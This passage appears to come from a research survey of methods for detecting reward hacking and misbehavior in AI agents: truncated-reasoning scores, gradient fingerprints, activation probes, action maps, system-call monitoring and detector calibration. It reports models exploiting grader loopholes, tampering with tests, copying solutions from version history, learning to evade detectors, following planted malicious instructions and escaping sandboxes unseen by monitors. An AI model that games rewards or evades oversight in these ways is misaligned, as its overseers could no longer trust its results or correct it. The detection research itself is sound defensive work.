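In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. If the grader has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it, which is called reward hacking. Ordinary training can cause this, but an auditor can usually compare the trained model with the same model before that training began.

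A monitor can often detect a hack by reading the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models that showed their reasoning stated a rationale for 72% of their exploits. A monitor that reads the reasoning would have missed the other 28%.

### Why the reasoning may not mention the shortcut

Most graders check only the final answer, so training gives a model no reason to describe how it reached that answer. A simple shortcut also takes so little work that the model doesn't need to write anything down. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this by putting the correct answer in front of each math problem, where it looks like a problem number. One problem began with "0." and asked how many carrots a horse could earn by jumping around a chessboard. The trained model worked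 out a profit of 2 carrots, then concluded that the maximum was 0 because the horse would pay more in rent than it earned.

The length of the reasoning doesn't reveal the hack either, because a model can write a long justification for an answer it copied. In these experiments, length changed in much the same way during training whether or not the model was hacking.

### Measuring how early the answer earns the reward

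Wang, Joshi and colleagues instead measure how much of the reasoning the model needs. They assume that exploiting a loophole is easier than doing the task, so a hacking model should be able to earn the reward after writing very little. Their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), has five steps:

1. Let the model write its full reasoning and answer.
2. Cut the reasoning short at several points.
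3. At each cut, insert the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately.
4. Score the forced answers with the same grader that the training used, including its flaws. For math, the team sampled five answers per cut and took the share that earned the reward.
5. Average the scores over all the cuts. This approximates the area under a curve of reward against the share of the reasoning used.

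Suppose there are five cuts. A model that takes a shortcut might score 0.9, 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.95. A model that does the work might score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.95, for an average of 0.47.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues assume that the model doesn't hack before reinforcement learning, so they use its average TRACE score at that point as the threshold. If that average were 0.6, the detector would flag the first response above and accept the second. At that point, the model mostly solves the easiest problems, which take little reasoning even without hacking. If the trained model needs even less reasoning on harder problems, it may be hacking.

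(A benchmark by Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, is also called TRACE. It is an unrelated set of 517 coding transcripts for testing how well AI judges recognize hacks.)

### Tests with planted loopholes

The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and a Llama model, on tasks with planted loopholes.

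| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Math | The correct answer appears as a problem number | Any negative number passes |
| Code | A correct program appears, with a request not to use it | Any program containing the keyword "else" passes |

Because they had planted the loopholes, they could label each response by testing whether it depended on one. For loopholes in the prompt, they replaced the hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed. For loopholes in the grader, they regraded the response with the grader's flaw fixed.

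They report F1, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of flagged cases that are real hacks:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a detector flags ten responses, eight of which are hacks, and misses eight other hacks, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.62.

One test used a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to use the hints. The detectors had to identify its hacks in a mixture of problems with and without hints. On math, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that read the reasoning leveled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter text monitor scored below 0.1. TRACE also exceeded 0.8 on math when only about a quarter of the training problems contained hints.

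Exploitation of the grader that accepted negative numbers was especially hard for the text monitor to detect. One model solved problems normally and then added a minus sign to the answer, so its reasoning looked honest. TRACE caught this because the forced answers were already negative at the early cuts, and the flawed grader rewarded them. Scoring those answers for correctness would have missed the hack.

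These comparisons probably understate what a text monitor could do today, because the Qwen2.5 models are far behind the best models of late 2026. But a better monitor may not be enough if the monitored model improves too. The math monitor mostly relied on logical errors in the reasoning, and stronger models made their reasoning look better and were harder to catch.

TRACE scores can also help find unknown loopholes. Wang, Joshi and colleagues sorted responses into two clusters by score and asked a language model how the clusters differed. It correctly identified the problem numbers as the loophole, but failed to when they clustered the responses by the text monitor's labels instead. However, they had already told it in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The experiment therefore shows that the scores separated the two kinds of problem, but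 not that the language model could have identified the loophole unaided.

### When little effort is honest and a hack takes work

A model can answer an easy question early without cheating. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) forced early answers on MMLU, a broad set of fairly easy questions, and found them accurate from the start of the reasoning. On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, accuracy started much lower and rose gradually. A fixed threshold could flag honest answers just because the questions were easy. Training can cause the same problem if it teaches a model to keep writing after it has settled on an answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on clean questions and adjusting the threshold, but they have not tested this.

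The opposite error occurs when a hack takes a lot of reasoning. Suppose an agent has to work out where the hidden tests are and how to read them. Its five scores might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 1, for an average of 0.48, almost the same as the honest model's 0.47. A text monitor may do better here. When Wang, Joshi and colleagues disguised a hint of 12 as 3 × 3 + 3, the model had to write out the calculation, which the monitor could then read.

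The method also fails if the original model already hacks, because that raises the threshold. And it can't score a response with no reasoning to cut. The smallest Qwen model learned to exploit the "else" loophole without writing any reasoning, so the team left it out of that comparison.

TRACE also needs a grader, which an auditor may not have once a model is in use. *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing each forced answer with the model's own final answer. The researchers gave a 3-billion-parameter model 50 math problems, with and without the answer as a hint. With the hint, the median response reached at least 80% agreement with its final answer after 3% of the reasoning, compared with 73% without it. The timing of this agreement separated the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.878. As with TRACE, easy problems sometimes produced early agreement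 without any hint.

### Grouping responses by their gradients

Gradients offer a way to examine how a model produced a response without cutting the reasoning short. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, start from the hypothesis that a model processes a problem differently when it uses a loophole, and that the difference affects which weight changes would make its response more likely. Their method, GRIFT, works as follows:

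1. Collect many prompts with the model's responses, including the reasoning.
2. Choose the five layers whose activations differ most from those of the layer before.
3. Attach small sets of extra weights, called adapters, to those layers and compute the gradient of the loss on each response with respect to the adapters.
4. Compress each gradient to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random matrix and scale the result to length 1. This is the response's fingerprint.
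5. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
6. Inspect the 16 responses closest to each cluster's center and decide which cluster contains the hacks.

If h and n are a fingerprint's squared distances from the centers of the hacking and honest clusters, the response gets the score

S = e⁻ʰ / (e⁻ʰ + e⁻ⁿ).

For example, h = 0.2 and n = 0.8 give S ≈ 0.65, which means that the response looks somewhat more like the hacks.

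Wang, Pham and colleagues tested GRIFT at several stages of training, while hacking was spreading but not yet universal. On coding problems with a planted solution, its F1 was around 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for a text monitor. On logic questions from law school admission tests, GRIFT scored about 0.8, TRACE 0.6 and the text monitor 0.4. The logic result is harder to interpret because those questions contained no planted loophole. GPT-5 labeled a response as a hack if it reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, but a model could also do that by making a mistake and then guessing correctly.

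On math, GRIFT scored 0.77 after 5 training steps and 0.76 after 10, while TRACE reached at most 0.53 in the early steps. TRACE did much better on similar hacks in the tests by Wang, Joshi and colleagues, but those tests began only after the hacking model was earning more reward than an honest one. GRIFT therefore seems better at detecting hacks early.

GRIFT did much worse later in training. By step 20, more than 90% of the math responses were hacks, and its F1 had fallen to 0.16. The clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size, so it splits the hacks between them instead of isolating the few honest responses. Wang, Pham and colleagues argue that detection matters less at that stage. But an auditor given a finished model doesn't know what share of its responses are hacks, and the algorithm returns two clusters whatever that share is.

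The inspection in step 6 is a small amount of supervision, 32 responses in all, that TRACE and the text monitor did not use. GPT-5.3 stood in for the human inspector and was not told what the loophole was. It labeled far too many responses honest. At one stage of training on code, it labeled every response it inspected from the better cluster honest, while the counterfactual test put the honest share at 55%. It still chose the right cluster each time, because it only had to tell which one looked better. An inspector who reads the reasoning could choose the wrong cluster if the hacks left no visible sign in the text.

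### What labeled examples add

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, use many labeled examples to detect reward hacking. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3 8B and used GPT-5.4 to judge most of them. To get enough hacks, they told Qwen3 8B to pass the visible tests "by any means necessary". Their detector, HackTrace, combines simple features of the finished files with probes that read the model's activations as it writes code. It doesn't measure effort.

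Within each problem, HackTrace ranked hacks above other attempts with an AUROC of 0.997, and it caught 99% of hacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The file features alone reached 0.985, so most of these hacks were visible in the code. HackTrace also worked on attempts made without the instruction to pass by any means, where its different versions had AUROCs between 0.96 and 1.00. This is better than the result Hollinsworth and colleagues got when they moved from instructed to spontaneous lies, although one of the two tests contained only 37 hacks.

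The accuracy of activation-based detectors depended heavily on which attempts were labeled as hacks. If the labels mark only successful hacks, an attempt counts as normal when the agent deletes one failing test but still fails because of another. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained on such labels had AUROCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for recognizing attempted hacks. Labeling all attempts as hacks, successful or not, raised the AUROCs to between 0.96 and 0.998.

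Labels help less with hacks they don't cover. When Jiang and colleagues removed all examples of test tampering from the training data, the main probe's AUROC for tampering fell from 0.97 to 0.76. They also applied their probes to a different coding environment, with code written by another model. The main probe, which had done best in validation on the labeled data, scored 0.63, while an alternative that had done slightly worse in validation scored 0.92. An engineer with no labels from the new environment would probably have chosen the main probe.

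### When the detector's score becomes a penalty

Developers may also want to use a detector to prevent hacks, for example by filtering the training data. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped training before hacking became dominant, sampled new answers that the grader accepted, removed those that GRIFT flagged, and trained the model on the rest. The model's true accuracy on math rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 35.0% when they used TRACE to choose the answers and 32.0% when they chose them at random. Training without any loophole gave 48.4%.

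Another option is to subtract the detector's score from the reward:

reward = G − λs,

where G is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails, s is the suspicion score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a hack that passes has s = 0.88 and an honest failure has s = 0.16. With λ = 0.5, the hack earns 0.56 and the failure −0.08, so hacking still pays. With λ = 10, they earn −7.8 and −1.6, and the honest failure is better.

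Jiang and colleagues used HackTrace as a penalty in training. Without the penalty, 82–91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks. With λ at 2 or 10, 1–5% were, and the share of attempts that passed without hacking rose from 5–8% to 27–32%. With λ at 0.5, 81% of passing solutions were still hacks, partly because the training set for that experiment included problems with faulty tests that only a hack could pass.

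Penalizing hacks with a detector can also train the model to evade that detector. Jiang and colleagues based a penalty on a word-frequency detector, which at first ranked hacks above honest solutions with an AUROC of 0.96. By step 240, its AUROC on the model's own solutions had fallen to 0.14, and 46% of passing solutions in late training were hacks. Hacks in the original data had usually named the shortcut in a comment, and the model had largely stopped writing such comments. HackTrace, which was not used in that training run, still flagged 96% of the hacks.

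Another penalty failed even though the model did not evade it. The penalty came from a probe that reads the model's activations after a question about whether it responded truthfully and a prefilled answer of "Yes". By step 360, none of the test solutions were hacks, but only 2% of attempts passed honestly, because 90% contained no code. The probe had come to penalize honest solutions by more than the reward for passing, so writing no code was safer. Judged only by the number of hacks, the training would have looked successful. A version of the probe trained on more complete labels did not have this problem.

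Other studies report mixed results from penalties. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models consistently learned to hack despite simple penalties from a probe or an AI judge. Simulated monitors that were less accurate but made random errors worked better, probably because a model can learn to use a kind of hack that a monitor always misses but can't learn to exploit random errors. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), by contrast, adjusting the reward with a monitor's score kept hacking low in all three training runs, and the monitors still recognized nearly all hacks afterward. Building one of the monitors directly into the training loss failed in one of three runs.

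Nobody has reported using TRACE as a penalty. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that a model penalized for early answers would learn hacks that earn the reward only after the full reasoning, and TRACE can't distinguish these hacks from honest work.

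## Comparing the actions of groups of agents

TRACE and GRIFT look for reward hacking within one model's responses. When several models attempt the same tasks and only some exploit a loophole, comparing their actions can also expose the reward hacking. Agents' logs record every command they run and every file they edit, but the logs are far too long for anyone to read in full. Hodoscope, a tool by Zhong and colleagues, finds the kinds of action that are unusually common in one group of runs and lists examples for a person, who reads them and judges which are misbehavior.

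### From logs to a map of actions

A group can be all the runs of one model on a benchmark, or all the runs of one model under a particular condition. Hodoscope works in five steps:

1. Split every run into actions. An action is one command or edit, together with the response it produced.
2. Have a language model summarize each action in two short lines, what the agent did and why it probably did it.
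3. Convert each summary into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings.
4. Project the embeddings onto a flat map on which similar actions lie close together.
5. Measure how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map, and subtract the average density of the other groups.

The summaries leave out the names of files, functions and projects, because otherwise the map might sort actions by project. Two agents that look for a function in different projects both get a summary like "Searched the codebase for a function definition", so their actions appear in the same place on the map.

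To estimate the density of group g at a point p, Hodoscope puts a small bell-shaped bump on each of the group's actions and averages the heights of the bumps at p. If this density is f_g(p) and there are K groups, the density difference is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1 / (K − 1)] Σ f_h(p),

where the sum runs over every other group h. Suppose that at one point, model A has a density of 0.30, model B 0.05 and model C 0.01. The difference for A is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, so the map shows that area in red when a reviewer selects A. For B it is 0.05 − 0.155 = −0.105, which shows as blue.

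A reviewer can explore the map by clicking on points or follow a suggested reading order. The order starts with the action in the most distinctive area, then repeatedly adds the action with the highest score. The score is a weight based on the action's density difference, multiplied by its distance from the nearest action already on the list. An action with a weight of 1 at a distance of 0.2 scores 0.2, while one with a weight of 0.5 at a distance of 1.5 scores 0.75 and is added first. Multiplying by distance keeps the list from filling up with near-copies of one action.

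### A loophole in Commit0

The Commit0 benchmark removes most of the code from a real software project, and an agent has to write it again. The original code was still in the project's version history. When Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models, MiniMax-M2.5 stood out for a cluster of commands that browse this history. In the examples they opened, the agent found the original code and copied it.

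OpenHands, which had run the evaluation, removed access to the history and retested the models to measure how much the copying had raised their scores. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, reports that MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% and that its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, because it could no longer skip work by copying.

Four other models each lost about 12.5 percentage points, which Neubig takes as a sign that they had used the history too. This evidence is weaker because all the published scores are multiples of 1/16, which suggests a test of 16 projects, in which case each of these models lost only two. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner, also got faster after the fix. However, *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026) reports that Claude Opus, like MiniMax-M2.5, had copied from the history.

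They also used Hodoscope to rediscover two known problems. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Comparing GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions revealed several kinds of cheating, such as editing the tests and adding code that handles only the tested cases. Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they already knew what cheating on it looked like. The other problem was in an evaluation of IQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench, where an outdated setup had left future fixes in the version history. Only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions used the main command for listing that history, but they formed a visible cluster.

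### How much reading the method saves

Zhong and colleagues measured the rank to first confirmed issue, which is the position on the reading list of the first action that is itself misbehavior. They used strict rules to decide what counted as misbehavior. On ImpossibleBench, for example, any edit to a test file counted. The ranks below are averages over ten trials, each using a random half of the actions.

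| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any use of density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, weaker language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The results for random order follow from how common the misbehavior was. If a share s of actions is misbehavior, someone reading in random order needs to read about 1/s actions to find the first case. The shares were 17.3%, 1.1% and 3.3%, which gives about 6, 89 and 30 actions. Someone who read a few of MiniMax-M2.5's actions on Commit0 would therefore probably have found the problem without a special tool.

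Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, the misbehavior formed such a dense cluster within its own group that reading the densest areas first worked almost as well. Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench. The standard outlier method looked for actions that didn't fit the other groups' clusters, and it did worse than Hodoscope even though the researchers used labels to choose its settings. The outlier method can't distinguish an unusual action that happens once from one that a model repeats.

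These ranks apply only if the reviewer is already looking at the right group. Someone who didn't know which of the 15 models on Commit0 to suspect might have to read the first few actions for each of them. That is still a small job, and the computing for the 11,855 actions in the SWE-bench comparison cost only about $35.

### Why a person reads the list

A language model could read the list instead, but it might not recognize a new trick. In a test of one action, one AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, classified the version-history exploit as routine until Zhong and colleagues described it. The same command often is routine, so a person who saw it in isolation might have given the same answer. A cluster of such commands in one model's runs is easier to recognize as a problem. The researchers also found that AI monitors often accepted an agent's justification for cheating.

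Once a person has identified a trick, an AI judge can look for more cases of it. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from Hodoscope to the instructions of judges on ImpossibleBench. AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.68 to 0.71 for GPT-4.1. For the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.93, and recall at a 5% false positive rate fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have drawn that judge's attention away from other kinds of cheating.

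### The choice of groups

Comparing groups misses a flaw that all the groups share equally, just as comparing a model with a reference model misses a flaw that both share. If models A, B and C in the earlier example all had a density of 0.30, the difference would be zero for each. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited successful runs on the benchmark Frontier Science and found that 65.0% of GPT-5.5's passing runs and 69.7% of Kimi-k2.6's had earned misleading credit, mostly by finding the paper behind a question and copying its solution. Comparing the two models would probably show little difference in how often they copied. Grouping the runs by whether the agent could reach the paper would make the copying much easier to see.

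A well-behaved comparison group also helps reveal habits that most models share. In Gui's tests, nearly every model tried to recover the answer to a coding problem, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not, so comparing the other models with Claude would reveal this behavior.

Comparing closely related models is a poor way to find inherited tricks. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared a model trained on another model's runs with the model that produced them. Their patterns of action differed about half as much as those of other pairs of models.

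Very rare misbehavior is also hard to find, whichever groups are compared. If an agent cheats in only one run, the cheating actions may not form a visible cluster.

### Most differences are harmless

Models differ in many ways unrelated to cheating. Oderinwale trained a classifier to identify which of ten coding agents had produced a run, using only the pattern of its actions. It was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Claude 4, for example, was unusually likely to read one file straight after another. Some differences came from the software that connects a model to its tools, so groups may stand out only because they use different software.

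A reviewer should expect most actions on Hodoscope's list not to be misbehavior. The first 20 actions included an average of only 1.2 that met the strict criteria for misbehavior on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench, compared with 0.2 and 0.7 in random lists.

Some apparent patterns may not be real. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested methods in which a language model searches for patterns in another model's behavior. About 40% to 95% of the patterns these methods reported were false. The paper did not test Hodoscope, but Hodoscope's developers point out that its density difference isn't a statistical test either.

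The remedy is to test each suspected pattern on new outputs. One such procedure gives each pattern an e-value, which works like the winnings from a $1 bet that the pattern exists. If it doesn't exist, the expected winnings are at most $1. With K patterns and a target of at most a share α of false discoveries on average, the procedure finds the largest k for which

k × (the k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α

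and keeps the k patterns with the largest e-values. Suppose there are ten patterns with e-values of 150, 60, 20 and seven below 10, and α is 0.1. The product of k and the e-value must then be at least 100. It is 150 for k = 1, 120 for k = 2 and 60 for k = 3, and it stays below 100 after that, so the procedure keeps two patterns. In the tests by Madras and colleagues, this brought false discoveries down to around the 10% target but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average, because half of the queries went to testing. Their own method, which adjusts to the number of patterns actually tested, recovered more of them.

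*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to pairs of models. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference. The researchers then test that difference on answers the language model hasn't seen. Passing this test shows that the difference is real, but a person still has to decide whether it is bad.

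### Recording what an agent's programs do

Hodoscope's summaries may remove the detail that would have exposed a problem. The summaries omit file names, so an agent that opens a file of hidden tests and one that opens ordinary code could both get the summary "Read a range of lines from a source file". The reviewer can still click on a point to see the original action, but has little reason to choose that point over thousands of others.

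The original log can be incomplete too. If an agent runs a script that reads private keys and uploads them, its log may show only one successful command. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records network traffic and system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system. These records cover every program the agent starts, so they would show the script opening the keys and contacting an outside computer. Monitoring did not measurably slow the agents down.

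AgentSpy condenses each run into three lists with counts: the commands it ran, the files it read or wrote, and the computers it contacted. To compare runs a and b, it converts the counts in each list to proportions and calculates

similarity = Σ min(p_a, p_b) / Σ max(p_a, p_b),

where p_a and p_b are an item's proportions in the two runs. If run a divides its connections equally between two computers and run b contacts only the first, the similarity is (0.5 + 0) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.33. The overall score is the average for the three lists.

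Bühler and colleagues tested three models on 77 tasks, with three runs of each. In 92.2% of comparisons, runs of the same task were more similar to each other than runs in a set that included another task. This was a fairly easy test because they had picked the other task to be as different as possible.

The records were more informative about runs that had passed. In 88 combinations of model and task, all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers read the reports for each and found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of the combinations, including 7% in which the agent had read the files used for grading. In 17%, the agent reached the result without using some or all of the developers' guidance. Only one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the grading files, so a comparison between models would probably have exposed this. The similarity score compares an agent only with itself, so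 it could miss a shortcut that the agent takes in every run.

AgentSpy can also raise alarms by fixed rules, for example when a program reads a private key or contacts an unapproved computer. In 25 of 50 test runs, the agent's guidance files contained malicious instructions, and the agent carried them out in 18. The rules caught 14 of these and raised no alarms in the other 32 runs. All four misses involved the same attack, which changed a project's settings so that the agent might later send its code to an attacker. The change broke no rule because it affected only files the agent was allowed to edit. Comparing system-call records between groups might reveal such a change without a rule for it, unless the other groups made it too, but neither team has reported trying this.

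## Setting thresholds and testing detectors without real failures

Harmless runs, like the 32 that raised no alarm in AgentSpy's test, are easy to collect, so an engineer can gather more of them to estimate the false positive rate more precisely. But someone would have to write more attacks, and these might not resemble a real attacker's. Any detector built without positive examples has the same problem.

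### What clean cases can establish

To set a threshold, an engineer scores some clean cases and picks a value that few of them exceed. These can't be cases the detector learned from. Suppose a Mahalanobis detector learns the mean and covariance of 100 activations from 200 trusted examples, and the activations follow a bell curve. The 200 examples typically score about 10, and probably none exceeds 12. New cases that are just as normal typically score about 14, because the estimated mean and covariance fit the 200 examples better than they fit new cases. A threshold of 12 would therefore wrongly flag about 95% of the new cases.

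The engineer therefore needs a separate calibration set of n clean cases. A new case with score s then gets a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration cases that score at least s) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 999 calibration cases score at least as high as a new case, the new case's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. A normal case from the same source is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of 1,000, so the chance that it gets a p-value of 0.01 or less is at most 1%. This holds for any distribution of scores. With n calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false positive rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999.

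The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With 999 cases and a target of 1%, the true rate for any one set will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. The guarantee no longer holds if the new traffic differs from the calibration set, as it did when Chen and colleagues gave their detector an unfamiliar kind of harmless text.

The rule of three is a quick way to check any fixed threshold. If the true false positive rate is r, the chance of seeing no alarms in n independent clean cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about 5% when r = 3/n. An engineer who sees no alarms can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. AgentSpy's 32 runs without an alarm rule out only rates above about 9%. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the engineer needs about 30,000 clean cases with no alarms, or about 47,000 with one.

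These numbers are valid only if the cases are independent and the engineer chose the detector in advance. A hundred runs of each of 300 tasks provide less evidence than single runs of 30,000 different tasks. If an engineer tries 20 unrelated detectors whose true alarm rates are all 3/n, there is a 64% chance that at least one raises no alarms and appears to pass.

### Rare failures and many false alarms

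A detector with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a million transcripts contain 100 failures, and the detector catches 90 of them.

| False positive rate | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

At five minutes per alarm, reading them all takes about 840 hours at the higher rate and about 16 at the lower one. If failures are rare enough, nearly every case with a p-value as low as 0.005 is normal, so a p-value of 0.005 doesn't mean that a case has a 99.5% chance of being a failure.

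The table makes detectors look better than they would be in practice, because raising the threshold to avoid false alarms normally lowers recall too. Suppose the scores of normal cases and failures both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and failures average 2 points higher. The AUROC is 0.92, which would be a good result in most of the studies above. But the detector catches only 37% of failures at a false positive rate of 1%, and 4% at a rate of 0.01%. Catching 90% at the 0.01% rate would require the averages to be 5 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.9998.

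Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search. Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests because a configuration error had connected a supposedly closed simulation to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

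Using two stages saves labor, but a failure is detected only if both stages catch it. If the first stage catches 95% of failures and the second catches 90% of those it receives, the overall recall is about 86%. A failure can also be missing from the data. Anthropic's earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts left out a group of runs that also had internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. The company found the omission while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

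### Measuring recall with planted failures

In principle, people could measure a detector's recall by reading a random sample of transcripts and checking what fraction of the failures it flagged. But if there are 100 failures in a million transcripts, a sample of 10,000 would contain about one.

Comparing two detectors can give a rough estimate of recall with less reading. Suppose people check every alarm and confirm 40 failures found by detector A and 30 found by detector B, with 20 on both lists. A caught 20 of B's 30, which suggests that A's recall is two-thirds and that there are 60 failures in total, 10 of which both detectors missed. This estimate assumes that the detectors miss failures independently, but Johnston and colleagues' activation-based detectors tended to fail on the same tasks. The estimate also doesn't count failures that neither detector can recognize.

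Researchers therefore usually plant failures, by training a model organism or by putting known attacks into a test. A detector with recall R catches all of n independent failures with probability Rⁿ. When R = 0.86, the probability of catching 20 out of 20 is 5%, so a detector that does this has a recall above 86% with 95% confidence. With one miss in 20, that limit falls to 78%. Supporting a recall above 99% would take 299 failures without a miss.

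Anthropic's search found all four known incidents, which by the same formula supports a recall of only 47%. Even that figure is optimistic, because the four incidents weren't independent. They all came from tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic had already studied them when it designed the search.

The 86% applies only to failures like the planted ones. If all 20 cases are prompts with the same trigger in the same model, they provide strong evidence about that trigger but almost none about other backdoors or about deception without a trigger. Failures that people found by hand are also a biased sample, because they are probably easier to notice than the ones people missed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used such examples to estimate how often its monitor misses cheating, but it still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

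Recall can also change when the monitored model does, so a figure measured on last year's model may be too high for this year's. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes (isolated computing environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. In AISI's technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had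 expected.

### Holding out whole kinds of failure

Most tests divide examples at random, so the detector's builders see some of every kind of failure before the final test. A better design holds out whole kinds of failure. Suppose researchers have five: codeword backdoors, backdoors triggered by meaning, deliberate underperformance, test tampering and lies by omission. They choose the method, layer and threshold using four kinds, test the result on the fifth, and repeat until each kind has been held out once. Jiang and colleagues held out one kind by removing test tampering from their training data, and their main probe became much worse at detecting it.

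Researchers should report the detector's score on each kind of failure as well as the average. For example, recalls of 95%, 90%, 90%, 85% and 20% average 76%, which hides that the detector misses 80% of one kind of failure.

Each kind also needs harmless cases that match it in everything except the failure. Otherwise a detector can succeed by recognizing something irrelevant, such as Bob's name in the prompts for the first quirky models. It helps if the people running the detector don't know what the other team planted. In 2025, AISI used a contest of this type, called an auditing game, to evaluate ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

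If a detector catches all five held-out kinds of failure, the same formula gives it only a 55% chance of catching a sixth. The formula treats the sixth kind as a random draw from the same pool as the first five. But researchers can plant only failures they have thought of, so the ones that matter most may not be in that pool.

### How labels get into label-free results

Even when a detector is trained without labels, researchers often use the test labels to make choices that a real user would have to make without any, which can raise the detector's score.

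| Choice | How labels affect it | What a user without real failures could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of a probe | Researchers keep the sign with the higher AUROC | Set the sign using stand-in examples |
| Layer or token position | They report the best one | Fix one in advance or combine them all |
| Threshold | They use the value that gives the best result | Set it on clean cases only |
| Length of training or search | They stop when accuracy peaks | Fix the number of steps in advance |
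| Trusted examples or audit prompts | They include material close to the known failure | Let someone who doesn't know the failure choose |
| Cases included in the average | They leave out those that break the method's assumptions | Report the average with and without them |

All of these appeared in earlier sections. For example, Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose each unsupervised probe's sign and layer, and Keenan and colleagues used the best threshold for each run-time detector.

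Choosing the sign or layer that scores best on a small test set can make a useless detector look good. With 10 failures and 10 normal cases, the AUROC of random scores has a standard deviation of about 0.13. Keeping the better of the two signs raises the average AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.61. Picking the best of 32 layers, with the sign fixed, would raise it to about 0.77 if the layers were independent, but they aren't, so the real effect is smaller. With 1,000 cases of each type, the best of 32 useless layers would average only about 0.53, even if the layers were independent.

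Even with a large test set, the layer that best detects a planted backdoor may not be the one that best detects the failure the user is worried about.

The threshold matters just as much. In the bell-curve example, a threshold halfway between the two averages gives a recall of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%. A paper could report this as 84% balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of normal cases that pass). But someone monitoring a million transcripts would get about 160,000 false alarms, and if they raised the threshold enough to avoid them, they would catch almost no failures.

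### Choosing a detector with few labels or none

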